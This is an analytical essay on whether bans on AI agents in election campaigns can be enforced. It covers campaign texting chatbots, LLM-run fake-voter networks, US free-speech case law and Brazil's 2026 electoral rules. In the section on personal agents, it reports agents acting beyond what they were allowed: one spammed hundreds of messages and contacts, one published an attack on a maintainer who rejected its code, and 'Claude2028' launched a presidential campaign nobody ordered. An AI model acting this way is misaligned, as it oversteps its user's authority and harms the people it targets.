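# Can Bans on AI Agents in Political Campaigns Be Enforced?

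## What a ban would forbid and what enforcing it takes

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, such as posting, messaging or paying, with little human direction. American campaigns used agents to communicate with voters on a new scale in the 2026 midterm elections. Brazil has already written rules on robots and chatbots for its 2026 elections, a few American states require campaign chatbots to identify themselves, and OpenAI limits what campaigns may do with its models. More rules are under discussion. Whether anyone can enforce such rules depends on exactly what they forbid and how many steps must succeed between a violation and a penalty.

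The principal is the person or organization an agent acts for. An intermediary is a company whose service the agent must use to reach voters, such as a social platform, a phone carrier or a payment firm. A model provider, which runs an AI model and sells access to it, is also an intermediary. However, a principal can do without one by downloading an open-weight model (a model whose files are public) and running it privately.

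Most of these parties were involved in the April 2026 race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts from a "virtual assistant" that offered to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The principal was Defend Our Courts, an outside group. Convos, a startup that sells texting software to campaigns, built the assistant with the group, and phone carriers delivered the messages. Taylor's campaign said it "can't control the activity of outside groups in this race". A ban that bound only candidates would not have covered this operation.

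An AI agent has no legal personhood, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* points out, and nobody can sue it in its own name. Enforcement therefore has to target a principal or an intermediary, so it matters who the principal is.

Much of the AI in politics falls outside the definition. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, which FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites, 59 percent of consultants said they used AI at least weekly, but a consultant who asks a chatbot for a draft speech is not running an agent. Some uses that few people would want to ban fall inside it. Republican campaigns use a platform called Aaru, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported, which replicates pools of voters with AI agents so that the campaign can poll them. Those agents never contact a real voter,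 yet a rule that said "no AI agents in campaigns" would forbid them. So a ban has to name the conduct it is after, and there are roughly four candidates:

- A campaign or a group that supports it runs a chatbot openly and tells voters that it is a machine.
- A campaign or a foreign state runs accounts that pass for ordinary citizens.
- A voter's personal agent posts or donates for its user.
- An agent campaigns although nobody told it to.

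### Chatbots that campaigns run openly

AI agents that text with voters are already ordinary. Convos trains an agent on candidate biographies, policies and event details supplied by the client, and the agent then texts voters and answers their replies, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that such agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, and that they record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, uses them in his campaign even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI".

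Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, its chief executive told NPR (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). By the summer it had reached about half that number. A competitor, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. The Wisconsin rate was similar, with a little over 10,000 replies from 1.1 million recipients. Of those who respond to Vector's texts, 10 to 20 percent go on for ten messages or more, and a few talk to the agent for hours. Nobody has a national count, partly because the vendors' clients prefer not to advertise what they are doing.

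Calling these chatbots "disclosed" slightly overstates the case. Convos encourages its clients to say in the opening text that an AI is writing, but Campaigns & Elections does not report that it requires them to. North Dakota and California require this disclosure in the first message. Twenty-nine states have passed laws on political deepfakes, but, as Deseret News noted, those laws do not govern how a chatbot describes a candidate. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that voters may receive false information, or promises that the campaign would not endorse.

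Even in this easy case, it is hard to define which agents a ban would cover. A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over when the voter answers, but according to the trade-press account of Convos, its agent sends the opening texts itself. A ban on agents that *initiate* contact would therefore catch some vendors and miss others, and a vendor could escape it by paying someone to press send. A co-founder of Convos also told Wisconsin Public Radio that his product differs from ChatGPT and Gemini because it relies solely on the client's data, though CBS News describes campaign texting agents in general as running on the same kind of technology as those two. A rule that applied only to "generative AI" would invite vendors to make the co-founder's argument in court.

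### Accounts that pass for voters

The most thoroughly described network dates from 2024, when Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, found at least 686 X accounts that posed as American conservatives and had posted more than 130,000 times, always in reply to real users. A language model wrote the replies. The two Clemson University researchers worked this out from fragments of its instructions that the software sometimes posted by mistake. They also used the fragments to work out that the operator had started with an OpenAI model and switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, an open-weight model tuned to refuse less. They did not learn who the operator was, but the targets, which included two Republican primaries and a North Carolina voter ID law, looked to them more like those of a domestic campaign than a foreign state.

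Reports have multiplied since then, but many leave open whether an agent was involved. The evidence is strongest for a network of AI-assisted accounts whose personas claimed to be American, Australian or Filipino. In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) judged it very likely that the network came from China and that a language model was helping to run it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented US-based personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, tasks that make up much of an agent's work. The Russian operators in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) used ChatGPT to write comments that then appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, but they may have used it only as a writing tool, with no agent involved.

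The same doubt applies to the AI-generated pro-Trump influencers of 2026. The New York Times found at least 304 such accounts on TikTok, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. AI made the faces, but BizRepublic reported that it was unclear who was behind the accounts or whether anyone coordinated them. Days before the midterms, the analysis firm Graphika identified accounts on X, likely linked to China, that posed as US voters, but Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, does not mention AI in connection with them. Fake voters are well documented, including ones whose posts a model wrote. Accounts that an agent runs from end to end are much harder to find in the record, and a law against agents would require proof that an agent ran the account that way.

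Few people seem to see most of this material. The 686 accounts collected 3,131 likes in total. When X announced that a Chinese bot farm was turning Americans against data centers, Darren Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts, all with zero engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. As DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 review by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, argues that commentators overstated the effect of generative AI on the 2024 elections, because it is hard to reach people and harder to persuade them in large numbers.

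However, Deseret News cites several recent studies in which language models persuaded people better than humans did, or shifted voters' preferences more than video ads. But a model has to get someone's attention before it can persuade them, and the 2024 network did not answer people's replies. Newer agents could carry on a conversation, so the small audiences of past networks are weak evidence that future audiences will be small.

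### Personal agents, and agents that nobody instructed

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own device, made personal agents popular with hobbyists in early 2026. It works in the background, remembers what its user has told it and acts on a schedule. Rippberger's *PolitiClaw* presents a plugin that turns OpenClaw into a "political co-pilot". It would take little more to build an agent that argues with neighbors online or sends twenty dollars to a candidate, but nobody seems to have documented one doing either at any scale, so this case is mostly a forecast.

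Agents that campaign unasked are rarer still, but examples of agents doing other things unasked are easy to find. A software engineer in North Carolina gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Willison (2026) describes an agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used charting library, after he turned down code it had submitted. A similar attack on a city council candidate would be an election matter.

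The nearest thing to a political example is "Claude2028", a novelty campaign described in Muir's *The AI candidate running for the White House*. It began when Jenny Nicholson, a former advertising creative, joked to Anthropic's Claude model about a "Claude for President" sticker. Within an hour the software had produced campaign principles and a website without her involvement, and it now posts and answers email on its own. Nicholson never ordered a campaign, but she knows about this one and lets it continue, which arguably makes her its principal. An owner who didn't know that an agent had campaigned overnight would have a better excuse.

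### From violation to penalty

Enforcing any of these bans takes five steps.

1. Define: lawmakers state which conduct is forbidden, clearly enough for a court to apply.
2. Detect: someone notices the conduct and recognizes that an agent is behind it.
3. Trace: an investigator establishes, to the standard of proof that the law sets, which principal is behind the account, message or payment. The usual word for this is attribution.
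4. Reach: the authority gets hold of that principal, or of an intermediary that can act against the agent, if need be in another country.
5. Penalize: a court, regulator or company imposes a cost.

Without a definition there is no violation to count, so the first step is a precondition. The other four multiply:

P(punished) = P(detected) × P(traced, if detected) × P(reached, if traced) × P(penalized, if reached)

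If, to use invented numbers, detection and tracing each succeed 3 times in 10, and reach and penalty each succeed half the time, then about 2 violations in 100 end in punishment (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225), even though none of the four rates looks hopeless by itself. A principal who considered only the fine and the gain would go ahead unless the fine was more than about 44 times the gain.

The result would stay low even if some steps worked perfectly. Perfect detection would raise it to 0.075. If every foreign government and every judge cooperated, so that reach and penalty both went to 1, it would be 0.09.

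Running many accounts makes an operation easier to notice, but the chance of punishment can remain low. Suppose a principal runs ten accounts, each with an independent 0.3 chance of detection, and one discovery is enough to start an investigation. The chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. The chance of punishment is still only about 0.07, because the later steps cap it at 0.075 however many accounts there are.

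The step at which enforcement fails depends on the conduct. Detecting and tracing the Wisconsin chatbot took no effort, because the texts announced a virtual assistant and Defend Our Courts gave reporters its own figures. With those two factors set to 1 and the others unchanged, the chance of punishment is 1 in 4, and it should be much higher for a domestic group that talks to the press. The 686 accounts of 2024 were detected, but enforcement went no further.

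Tracing an operation is hard partly because nobody sees all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points in their work. In its Russian case, OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, where it offers no service. The operators connected through VPNs. A "very likely" origin is enough to close an account, but a criminal court would require stronger evidence and an identified defendant.

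### What "enforced" can mean

The product formula measures enforcement in the sense of authorities punishing violations. People who ask whether a ban "works" often mean whether it makes violations rare or too costly to run at scale. A ban can succeed in one sense and fail in another. X probably suspended those 59 Chinese accounts before they could gather a following, and the accounts harmed no voters, but the episode failed as punishment because no one is reported to have paid a fine.

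Rarity is the hardest of the three goals to measure. Linvill and Warren finished their study wondering how many similar networks remained unidentified, and if researchers find fewer, that could mean there are fewer or that they are better hidden. Rarity can also mislead, because a ban on all campaign agents would mostly remove the ones that tell people what they are. The open chatbots would probably disappear within weeks, since Convos and its competitors have company names and sales staff, but the ban would do little to the fake voters.

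Raising the cost of running a network of accounts is a more modest goal, and it does not require finding the principal. Linvill and Warren thought the network they studied was probably cheap to run compared with the human troll farms of 2016 and 2020. If every account needed its own phone number, payment card or verified person, an operator with a thousand accounts would have to pay for a thousand of them. The same requirement would be little burden to a voter whose personal agent posts on her behalf, since she needs only one account and already has a phone.

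## Defining the offense within free speech law

The wording of a ban determines what someone will later have to prove. If the offense is using an AI agent, an investigator has to show that software did the work, but if it is hiding who paid, a bank record may be enough, regardless of what wrote the message. In the United States, a judge can also block a rule that restricts too much protected speech, even if detectors can reliably identify AI agents.

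A rule on campaign agents could define the offense by the technology used, deception, concealed identity, scale or payment. To compare these options, suppose a volunteer tells her personal agent to support a candidate for Congress. Over a weekend, the agent finds 200 posts about the race and replies to each from her account, under her real name. Nobody pays her. She reads perhaps a dozen of the replies but would agree with all of them, and none contains a false statement. Few people would want her fined, but to an outsider her account looks much like a fake voter's.

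### Banning the technology

A ban on agents would apply to her most directly. The enforcer would have to prove that software wrote and posted the replies and that she gave it little direction. If she had approved each reply with a tap, the 200 posts would look the same to everyone else, and the only evidence of the difference might be in the logs on her laptop.

Legislators also have trouble defining AI. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) point out in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that a narrow definition lets a bad actor switch to another tool that produces the same lie. A broad one would cover photo editing, a voter's use of AI to translate her posts, and even autocomplete.

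Requiring a label instead of banning the tool reduces the problem but does not remove it. Adam Silver, who chairs California's campaign regulator, told Campaigns & Elections' *Q&A* that if every ad that used AI in any way had to carry a disclaimer, he would expect the disclaimer to appear on everything and voters to ignore it. He also cited research by the political consultants' association which found that the label changes how some voters take the message, so the requirement burdens the speaker.

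### Banning deception

Under a deception rule, the enforcer has to prove that something was false or misleading and, usually, that the speaker meant to mislead. In the volunteer's case, the only possible falsehood is the impression that she typed the replies herself. The rule would therefore apply to her only if it covered false impressions of authorship, not just false content. Read literally, such a rule would also apply to every politician who uses a speechwriter.

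California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, prohibited false content. It covered digitally created or altered audio and visual media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record, if such media were likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects or undermine confidence in the result. Almost anyone who received the material could sue, even over a repost. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025.

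In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes but found that the law failed in every other respect. Because the law regulated speech by its content, it faced strict scrutiny, which required the state to show that no less restrictive means would work. California had not explored alternatives such as counterspeech and fact-checking. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but permitted fakes that flattered one. It required no proof that anyone had been fooled or injured. Parodies were exempt only if they carried a disclaimer, which would often have filled the whole screen.

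Mendez also found the law too vague to apply. A fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders might hurt her with some viewers and help her with others, so a speaker can't know whether it is "likely to harm" her. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris parody was illegal, the lawyer took no position. If the state can't classify the video that prompted the lawsuit, it will struggle to classify thousands of less famous ones.

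In its order, the court suggests narrower laws that might survive, such as a ban on false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or one on false speech that actually causes voter intimidation. Violations would be easier to prove because the falsehood can be checked against an official calendar or a witness's account. But these laws would not cover most fake voters, since an invented citizen can praise a candidate without lying about the date of the election. AB 2839 would not have covered the volunteer's replies or the 2024 network's text posts either, because it applied only to sound and pictures.

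### Banning concealed identity

An account can hide who is speaking, and it can also hide that a machine writes its posts. The volunteer hides only her use of a machine. If she posted under a nickname, as many people do, she would hide her identity too.

The leading case on anonymous campaign literature is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it, and the state elections commission fined her $100. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the requirement. It held that freedom of speech protects an author's decision to stay anonymous, and that a state may burden political speech only through a narrowly drawn law that serves an overriding interest.

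Ohio had argued that names help the state catch fraud and libel, which is close to the modern argument for identifying bots. The Court answered that Ohio already banned false campaign statements directly, and that wrongdoers might give false names and addresses. An identification rule for agents has the same weakness, because honest users would comply but the operator of a fake network would not.

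However, the justices left room for "a more limited identification requirement" if a state could show that enforcement needed one. The label "automated" reveals much less than a name and address, and does not expose the author to the retaliation that worried the Court. Such labels are therefore easier to defend than compulsory names, and California's bot law requires them in some circumstances. But Mendez held in the AB 2839 case that even a purely factual disclosure gets strict scrutiny when the government forces it on noncommercial speech. It is unsettled whether a mandatory "automated" label would pass that test.

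### Limiting scale or payment

A limit on volume looks easier to enforce, since a platform can count posts without knowing what wrote them. Ohio's leaflet law included a crude version of such a limit, exempting personal correspondence unless the sender had it "reproduced by machine for general distribution". But a limit on each account can penalize ordinary users while missing a coordinated network. The 686 fake accounts of 2024 averaged about 190 posts each, so a cap of 199 political replies per account would miss the average account in that network but catch a volunteer who exceeded it. To apply a cap to the whole network, an investigator would first have to prove that one principal ran the accounts.

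A cap on campaign posts would also restrict retired people who argue about politics all day by hand. It might still face strict review. The *McIntyre* Court treated Ohio's law as a regulation of content because it covered only documents meant to influence voters, and a cap on campaign posts would be limited in the same way. A cap on automated posts about any subject would avoid that objection, but it would also cover weather alerts and train delay notices.

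American campaign law already uses payment as the dividing line. Federal law regulates contributions and expenditures, which include money or "anything of value" that someone gives or spends to influence a federal election. The enforcer has to prove the transfer and its purpose. Invoices and bank records often survive, and they identify people. A rule on paid operations would cover Convos and its clients but not the volunteer, who is unpaid and already had her agent. In *McIntyre*, the Court distinguished Ohio's leaflet rule from the mandatory disclosure of campaign spending, which it had approved in an earlier case.

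A rule requiring disclosure of payments would help most against the "trend simulation" that Silver describes. Someone pays agencies to post thousands of clips at once, and the platform's software registers the burst as a real trend and promotes the clips for free. Silver describes this as common in entertainment, but he was not aware that his commission had encountered it in politics yet. The rule would apply whether AI agents or teenagers posted the clips.

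The law still has to make the right party liable. California requires influencers paid by campaigns to include disclaimers, but Silver said his commission could not penalize an influencer who left one off, or the committee that had hired the influencer. It could act only against a committee that had failed to tell the influencer about the rule. AB 1130, a bill that cleared a state Senate committee in August 2026, would let the commission prosecute missing disclaimers. Making a rule based on payment cover AI agents is harder, because a principal who runs an open-weight model on his own machines may pay nobody for the messages.

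### Excluding agents as the law excludes foreign nationals

A ban could also depend on who the speaker is. Foreign nationals, except permanent residents, may not give money to American candidates or spend money on messages that expressly urge a vote for or against one. Two foreigners on temporary work visas challenged this rule, including Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer in New York who wanted to print flyers for Barack Obama and hand them out in Central Park. *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (Kavanaugh, 2011) upheld the rule. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge and now a Supreme Court justice, reasoned that the government may keep foreign citizens out of "activities of democratic self-government", and that financing campaigns is one of those activities. He assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found that the rule satisfied it.

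An AI agent might seem even more clearly an outsider than Bluman, a lawyer who lived in Manhattan. It has no citizenship or vote, and it will not live under whoever wins. If the government may exclude Bluman, it might also be able to exclude a program.

But the volunteer is an American citizen, and the replies express her views. Bluman's lawyers had pointed out that minors and American corporations can't vote either, yet may spend money on elections. Kavanaugh replied that the ban was meant to keep out non-Americans, not non-voters, and that corporations made up of citizens belong to the political community. If a corporation, which is no more human than an agent, may take part because there are citizens behind it, it is hard to see why software with a citizen behind it may not. McIntyre also had help from her son and a friend, who put leaflets on windshields for her. She wrote the leaflets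 herself, whereas the volunteer hasn't read most of her replies, but legal protection for speech does not usually depend on how closely a speaker has read what goes out in her name.

The ban upheld in *Bluman* is also narrower than a ban on agents would need to be. Kavanaugh read the statute to leave foreigners free to speak and spend money on political issues, as long as they did not expressly urge people to elect or defeat a candidate. He declined to decide whether Congress could go further. Posting 200 free replies may not count as spending, so even a Canadian who ran the same agent might fall outside the ban. The decision's authority is open to dispute. The Supreme Court affirmed it summarily, meaning without full consideration, and *Contextualizing Corruption*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that it "sits on shaky foundations".

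The analogy works better for an agent that campaigns without being told to, because then no citizen is speaking. Even so, readers might object to losing the speech. *McIntyre* quotes an earlier ruling that the worth of speech in informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source", although the sources it listed were corporations, associations, unions and individuals. Punishing the owner would also be difficult, because the owner may not have known about the campaigning, and Kavanaugh warned that criminal penalties under the foreign-money ban require proof that the defendant knew the law.

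Prohibiting AI agents run by foreign states requires no new legal theory, because the existing ban applies to a foreign principal's spending whatever tools the money buys. An investigator still has to prove that the principal is foreign, so defining the offense this way shifts the burden to tracing who is behind the agent.

### The case for a broad ban and the case for a narrow one

The strongest arguments for keeping undisclosed bots out of politics come from outside the law. In his 2023 Atlantic essay *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared software that passes for a person to counterfeit money and called for severe penalties for making it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari took up the comparison in his 2024 book *Nexus*. He would let bots join public conversations if they identify themselves, and he regards free speech as a right that belongs to humans.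 In his view, a person who argues with a disguised bot can't persuade it and, with everything she tells it, helps it to persuade her.

If they are right, a fake voter does harm whatever it says, because it makes people doubt real voters, just as forged banknotes make people doubt real money. Even if every reply from a network of fake voters were true, readers would still get a false idea of how many of their neighbors agree.

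Powers Gardner and Cleland start from the opposite principle, that conduct that is lawful without AI should generally remain lawful with it. They would punish specific wrongs: lies about how to vote, impersonation of candidates or officials, fabricated endorsements and concealment of who paid. The speaker would have to know that the statement was false and intend to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The law would apply only shortly before an election, and mainly to campaigns, committees and paid consultants. A robocall that gave the wrong election date would be illegal whether the voice was cloned or a hired actor's.

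Each element added to the definition of an offense makes the law more likely to survive a free speech challenge, but it also gives defendants another point to dispute, as a New Hampshire case shows. In January 2024, thousands of the state's voters received calls in which an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them to stay home. Prosecutors charged the consultant responsible under existing laws on voter suppression and impersonation of candidates. A jury acquitted him in 2025, after his lawyers argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate. Federal regulators still fined him $6 million under caller-ID rules.

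The two sides disagree most about fake supporters. Someone who runs a thousand fake voters need not misstate the election date, impersonate a politician or pay anyone, so Powers Gardner and Cleland's list would mostly leave out the practice that Dennett and Harari fear. A legislature could prohibit it without mentioning AI, by forbidding one person or organization to pose as many separate voters. That rule would cover a troll farm with human typists as well as the 2024 network, but not the volunteer, who has one account in her own name.

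This looks like the most promising definition, though it has problems. An investigator would still have to show that the accounts had a common operator. McIntyre, who acted almost alone, signed some of her leaflets in the name of plural "parents", so a court would want to know how many invented citizens it takes to turn protected anonymity into fraud.

### American law after the 2026 midterms

In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) voted not to write a rule for AI and issued guidance instead. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, had asked the commission to confirm by regulation that deliberately deceptive AI content counts as "fraudulent misrepresentation". According to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the existing ban on such misrepresentation is "technology neutral" and applies to AI as it does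 to forged signatures.

That ban covers only two kinds of impersonation. Candidates and their staff or representatives may not damage a rival by pretending to speak for him, and nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party to raise money. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* notes that the guidance doesn't settle whether a deepfake of a rival is a violation, and the Republican National Committee argued that it isn't. When Ron DeSantis's campaign shared AI images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, it did not claim to be Trump's campaign. The volunteer is safe under either reading because she speaks as herself, and the fake voters are, for the most part, safe too. By August 2026, the FEC had also lacked a quorum for more than a year.

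Senator Adam Schiff reintroduced the AI Ads Act on July 30, 2026, with Representative Ro Khanna's backing. WSJ Free Expression's *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine* reports that the bill would name AI in the fraud ban, extend the ban from candidates' own operations to anyone, and drop the requirement that the misrepresentation be damaging. Naming AI would probably change little, because the FEC already applies the ban to every technology. Extending the ban to anyone would matter much more. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Ads Act*, also covered people who pretend to speak for a "fictitious political committee or organization", which would catch a network posing as a grassroots group. The volunteer would be at risk only if her agent wrote something like "we at the campaign". A court would then have to decide whether she had committed fraud through a message she never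 read. Critics object that, without the damage requirement, the bill could reach ordinary digital advertising and satire.

By mid-2026, 31 states had deepfake laws. These laws rarely reach an agent that posts only text, and courts have ruled against several of them. In January 2026, a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law, which banned distributing deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people vote (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026).

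Montana's law was challenged in court during the campaign. A political committee had altered photographs of candidates on its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices began to investigate. Detection and tracing were easy because the committee and its treasurer were known. But the committee sued, and on September 16, seven weeks before the election, Judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing the law against it (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). The commissioner had already said he would dismiss the complaints, but Watters ruled anyway and found that the law probably violated the First Amendment.

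AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* notes that her order protects only the plaintiffs. Mendez's injunction against AB 2839 has the same limit. In theory, both states could still enforce their laws against anyone else, though a regulator who tried would risk another lawsuit.

Minnesota can still enforce its 2023 ban because a state legislator waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, a reason that has little to do with free speech. A federal appeals court held in February 2026 that this was too long, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Texas still has a 2019 law against fabricated videos in the last 30 days of a campaign. Powers Gardner and Cleland offer it as a model of narrow drafting but concede that it has not faced a challenge like the one in California.

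Hermani (2026) reported in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* that Michigan's disclosure law had produced one campaign finance complaint by mid-July. Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, complied with the law in an AI-generated ad that showed him driving a tractor toward the fallen Democratic governor. The ad ended with an AI version of the state's attorney general reading out the required disclosure. Nesbitt could easily turn the rule into a joke, and he could hardly have ignored it with his name on the ad, but the operator of an anonymous network has no such reason to comply.

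## Brazil's 2026 rules on robots and chatbots in campaigns

Brazil voted in October 2026 under rules that come close to a ban on campaign bots. Its Superior Electoral Court, the TSE, writes the detailed regulations for elections and also judges disputes about them, so it can act without waiting for a new statute. The court also faces fewer free speech obstacles than an American state does, because Brazil's constitution protects free expression but prohibits the anonymity that Margaret McIntyre won the right to in Ohio.

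The TSE's seven judges unanimously approved the new rules on March 2, 2026, in *Resolução nº 23.755*, which amends a 2019 regulation on campaign advertising. Justice Nunes Marques, who presented the text and later became the court's president, said it was not a package of measures to threaten and punish candidates. He wanted firm limits online and flourishing debate in the "real world", which he considered immune to algorithms.

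### What the articles forbid

Campaigns may talk to people through a chatbot or avatar, but Article 9-B requires them to say that the content is artificial and which technology made it. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* added this wording in 2024. The chatbot may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. If a campaign breaks these rules, the platform must take the content or the service offline, with or without a court order. Under this article alone, an assistant like the one that texted Wisconsin voters would be legal in Brazil if it named its technology, but it would be illegal, even with a label, if it introduced itself as Chris Taylor.

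Paragraph 1-C of Article 28 bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritizing candidates or parties, expressing opinions about them, or favoring or disfavoring anyone "directly or indirectly", even if the user asks. Nunes Marques said the aim was to keep algorithms from interfering in voters' choices.

Violations of this provision should be easy to detect and trace, because anyone can ask a chatbot whom to vote for and everyone knows which company runs it. Defining a violation is harder. The article forbids ranking candidates but doesn't say by what criterion, so it could cover an honest answer to a voter who asks who is ahead in the polls.

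Article 38-A deals with fake accounts. A court may order a platform to remove a profile if two conditions hold:

- The user is demonstrably false, or has no existence outside the digital world, which the article explains as "automated profile or robot".
- The profile's posts repeatedly commit an electoral crime, or repeatedly spread claims that could damage the integrity of the election and that the electoral courts have already found to be false or badly distorted.

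The court must guarantee a full defense, but it is unclear who would present one for a fictitious person. Platforms may delete false or automated profiles without going to court.

A Brazilian copy of the 686 fake voters of 2024 would therefore be safe from a removal order under this article, however many admirers of a candidate it invented, as long as it committed no crime and spread no such falsehoods about the election. The article also treats an automated profile and a nonexistent person as the same thing. The American volunteer whose agent posted 200 replies is a real person whose account was automated for a weekend. A court could hardly remove her profile under this article, but a platform might decide that its own power to delete "automated" profiles covered hers.

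The last prohibition, also in Article 9-B, is a blackout. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labeled. Nunes Marques said this would prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical moment. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, presume that the court was thinking of a 2025 case in Buenos Aires. Hours before a city election, a fake video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn.

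Boselli and his co-authors work for the free expression group ARTIGO 19 and two research organizations, Aláfia Lab and IRIS. They doubt that the blackout adds much, because Article 9-C already bans deepfakes at any time. The blackout also leaves a wide gap for AI agents, since an agent that argues about taxes in its own words, without imitating or quoting anyone, may continue through election day.

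### Justice Toffoli's "total" ban

At a seminar in the Dominican Republic in late July, Justice Dias Toffoli described a much broader rule. He said that promotion by chatbots or robots is "totally prohibited, regardless of whether it is fake or not fake". The content might even be true, he added, but the party or the candidate must do the promoting, according to a TSE bulletin (2026).

The articles on chatbots and robots are less strict. Article 9-B lets campaigns use chatbots if they disclose them. Under Article 38-A, a court can't remove a robot just because it is a robot. If the complaint is about false claims, someone must establish, among other things, that the claims are false.

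Toffoli may have meant something narrower. The word he used, *impulsionamento*, usually refers to boosting, which means paying a platform to show a post to more people. Before the official campaign, only parties, party federations and would-be candidates may buy boosting for political content, and only directly from the platform. Article 29 forbids paying people to post political content on their own profiles, including through the prize competitions for video clips that campaigns had used in the previous election. Brazil's Elections Law also bars campaigns from changing the reach of their advertising with digital tools that the platform does not provide. A party that ran a thousand robots to repost its video would probably break that law even if everything in the video was true. A labeled chatbot that answers voters' questions is different from those robots, but Toffoli's sentence, taken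 literally, would prohibit it.

He also described the blackout as covering AI content in general, although the text covers only new content that uses candidates and public figures. Federal prosecutors in the state of Rio Grande do Norte similarly overstated the rules. MPF's *Recomendação 03/2026* (2026) states that the March resolution introduced an "absolute" ban on synthetic images of candidates, labeled or not, but the resolution added such a ban only for the days around the vote.

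If a judge and a prosecutor's office both describe the rules as broader than they are, a cautious campaign may give up a chatbot it could legally run.

### The burden of proof and the platforms' liability

In Brazil, a judge hearing a complaint about synthetic content can require the accused to prove that the content is lawful. Article 9-I allows this when digital manipulation is so hard to demonstrate that proving it would be excessively burdensome for the accuser. The judge must give reasons for reversing the burden of proof. The accused must then show how and at which stages of production they used AI, and that the information is true. Nunes Marques's written reasons do not discuss the article, but its text gives the technical difficulty of proof as the justification.

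Boselli and colleagues call the idea well-intentioned but describe how a campaign could abuse it. Suppose a supporter posts a video they filmed of a candidate insulting a voter, and the candidate says it is a deepfake. The supporter never used AI, so there are no stages of AI production to document, and an ordinary phone video may have no technical record that would settle whether it is real. Someone who reposted the clip would have even less evidence. Many AI tools keep no verifiable logs, and detection software makes too many errors to serve as expert evidence alone. A campaign with good lawyers could therefore use the rule to draw its opponents into legal disputes over true material.

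The requirement that judges give reasons may limit this. Article 9-J, which Boselli and colleagues welcome, may also limit it by letting electoral courts sign agreements with universities for forensic help, but neither rule can supply evidence that never existed.

The reversal of the burden of proof also helps less with AI agents than it seems to. Because the burden moves to the accused, the accuser must first identify someone to accuse. The reversal covers violations of the articles on content, which do not include Article 38-A, so an accuser who says that a profile belongs to a robot still has to prove it.

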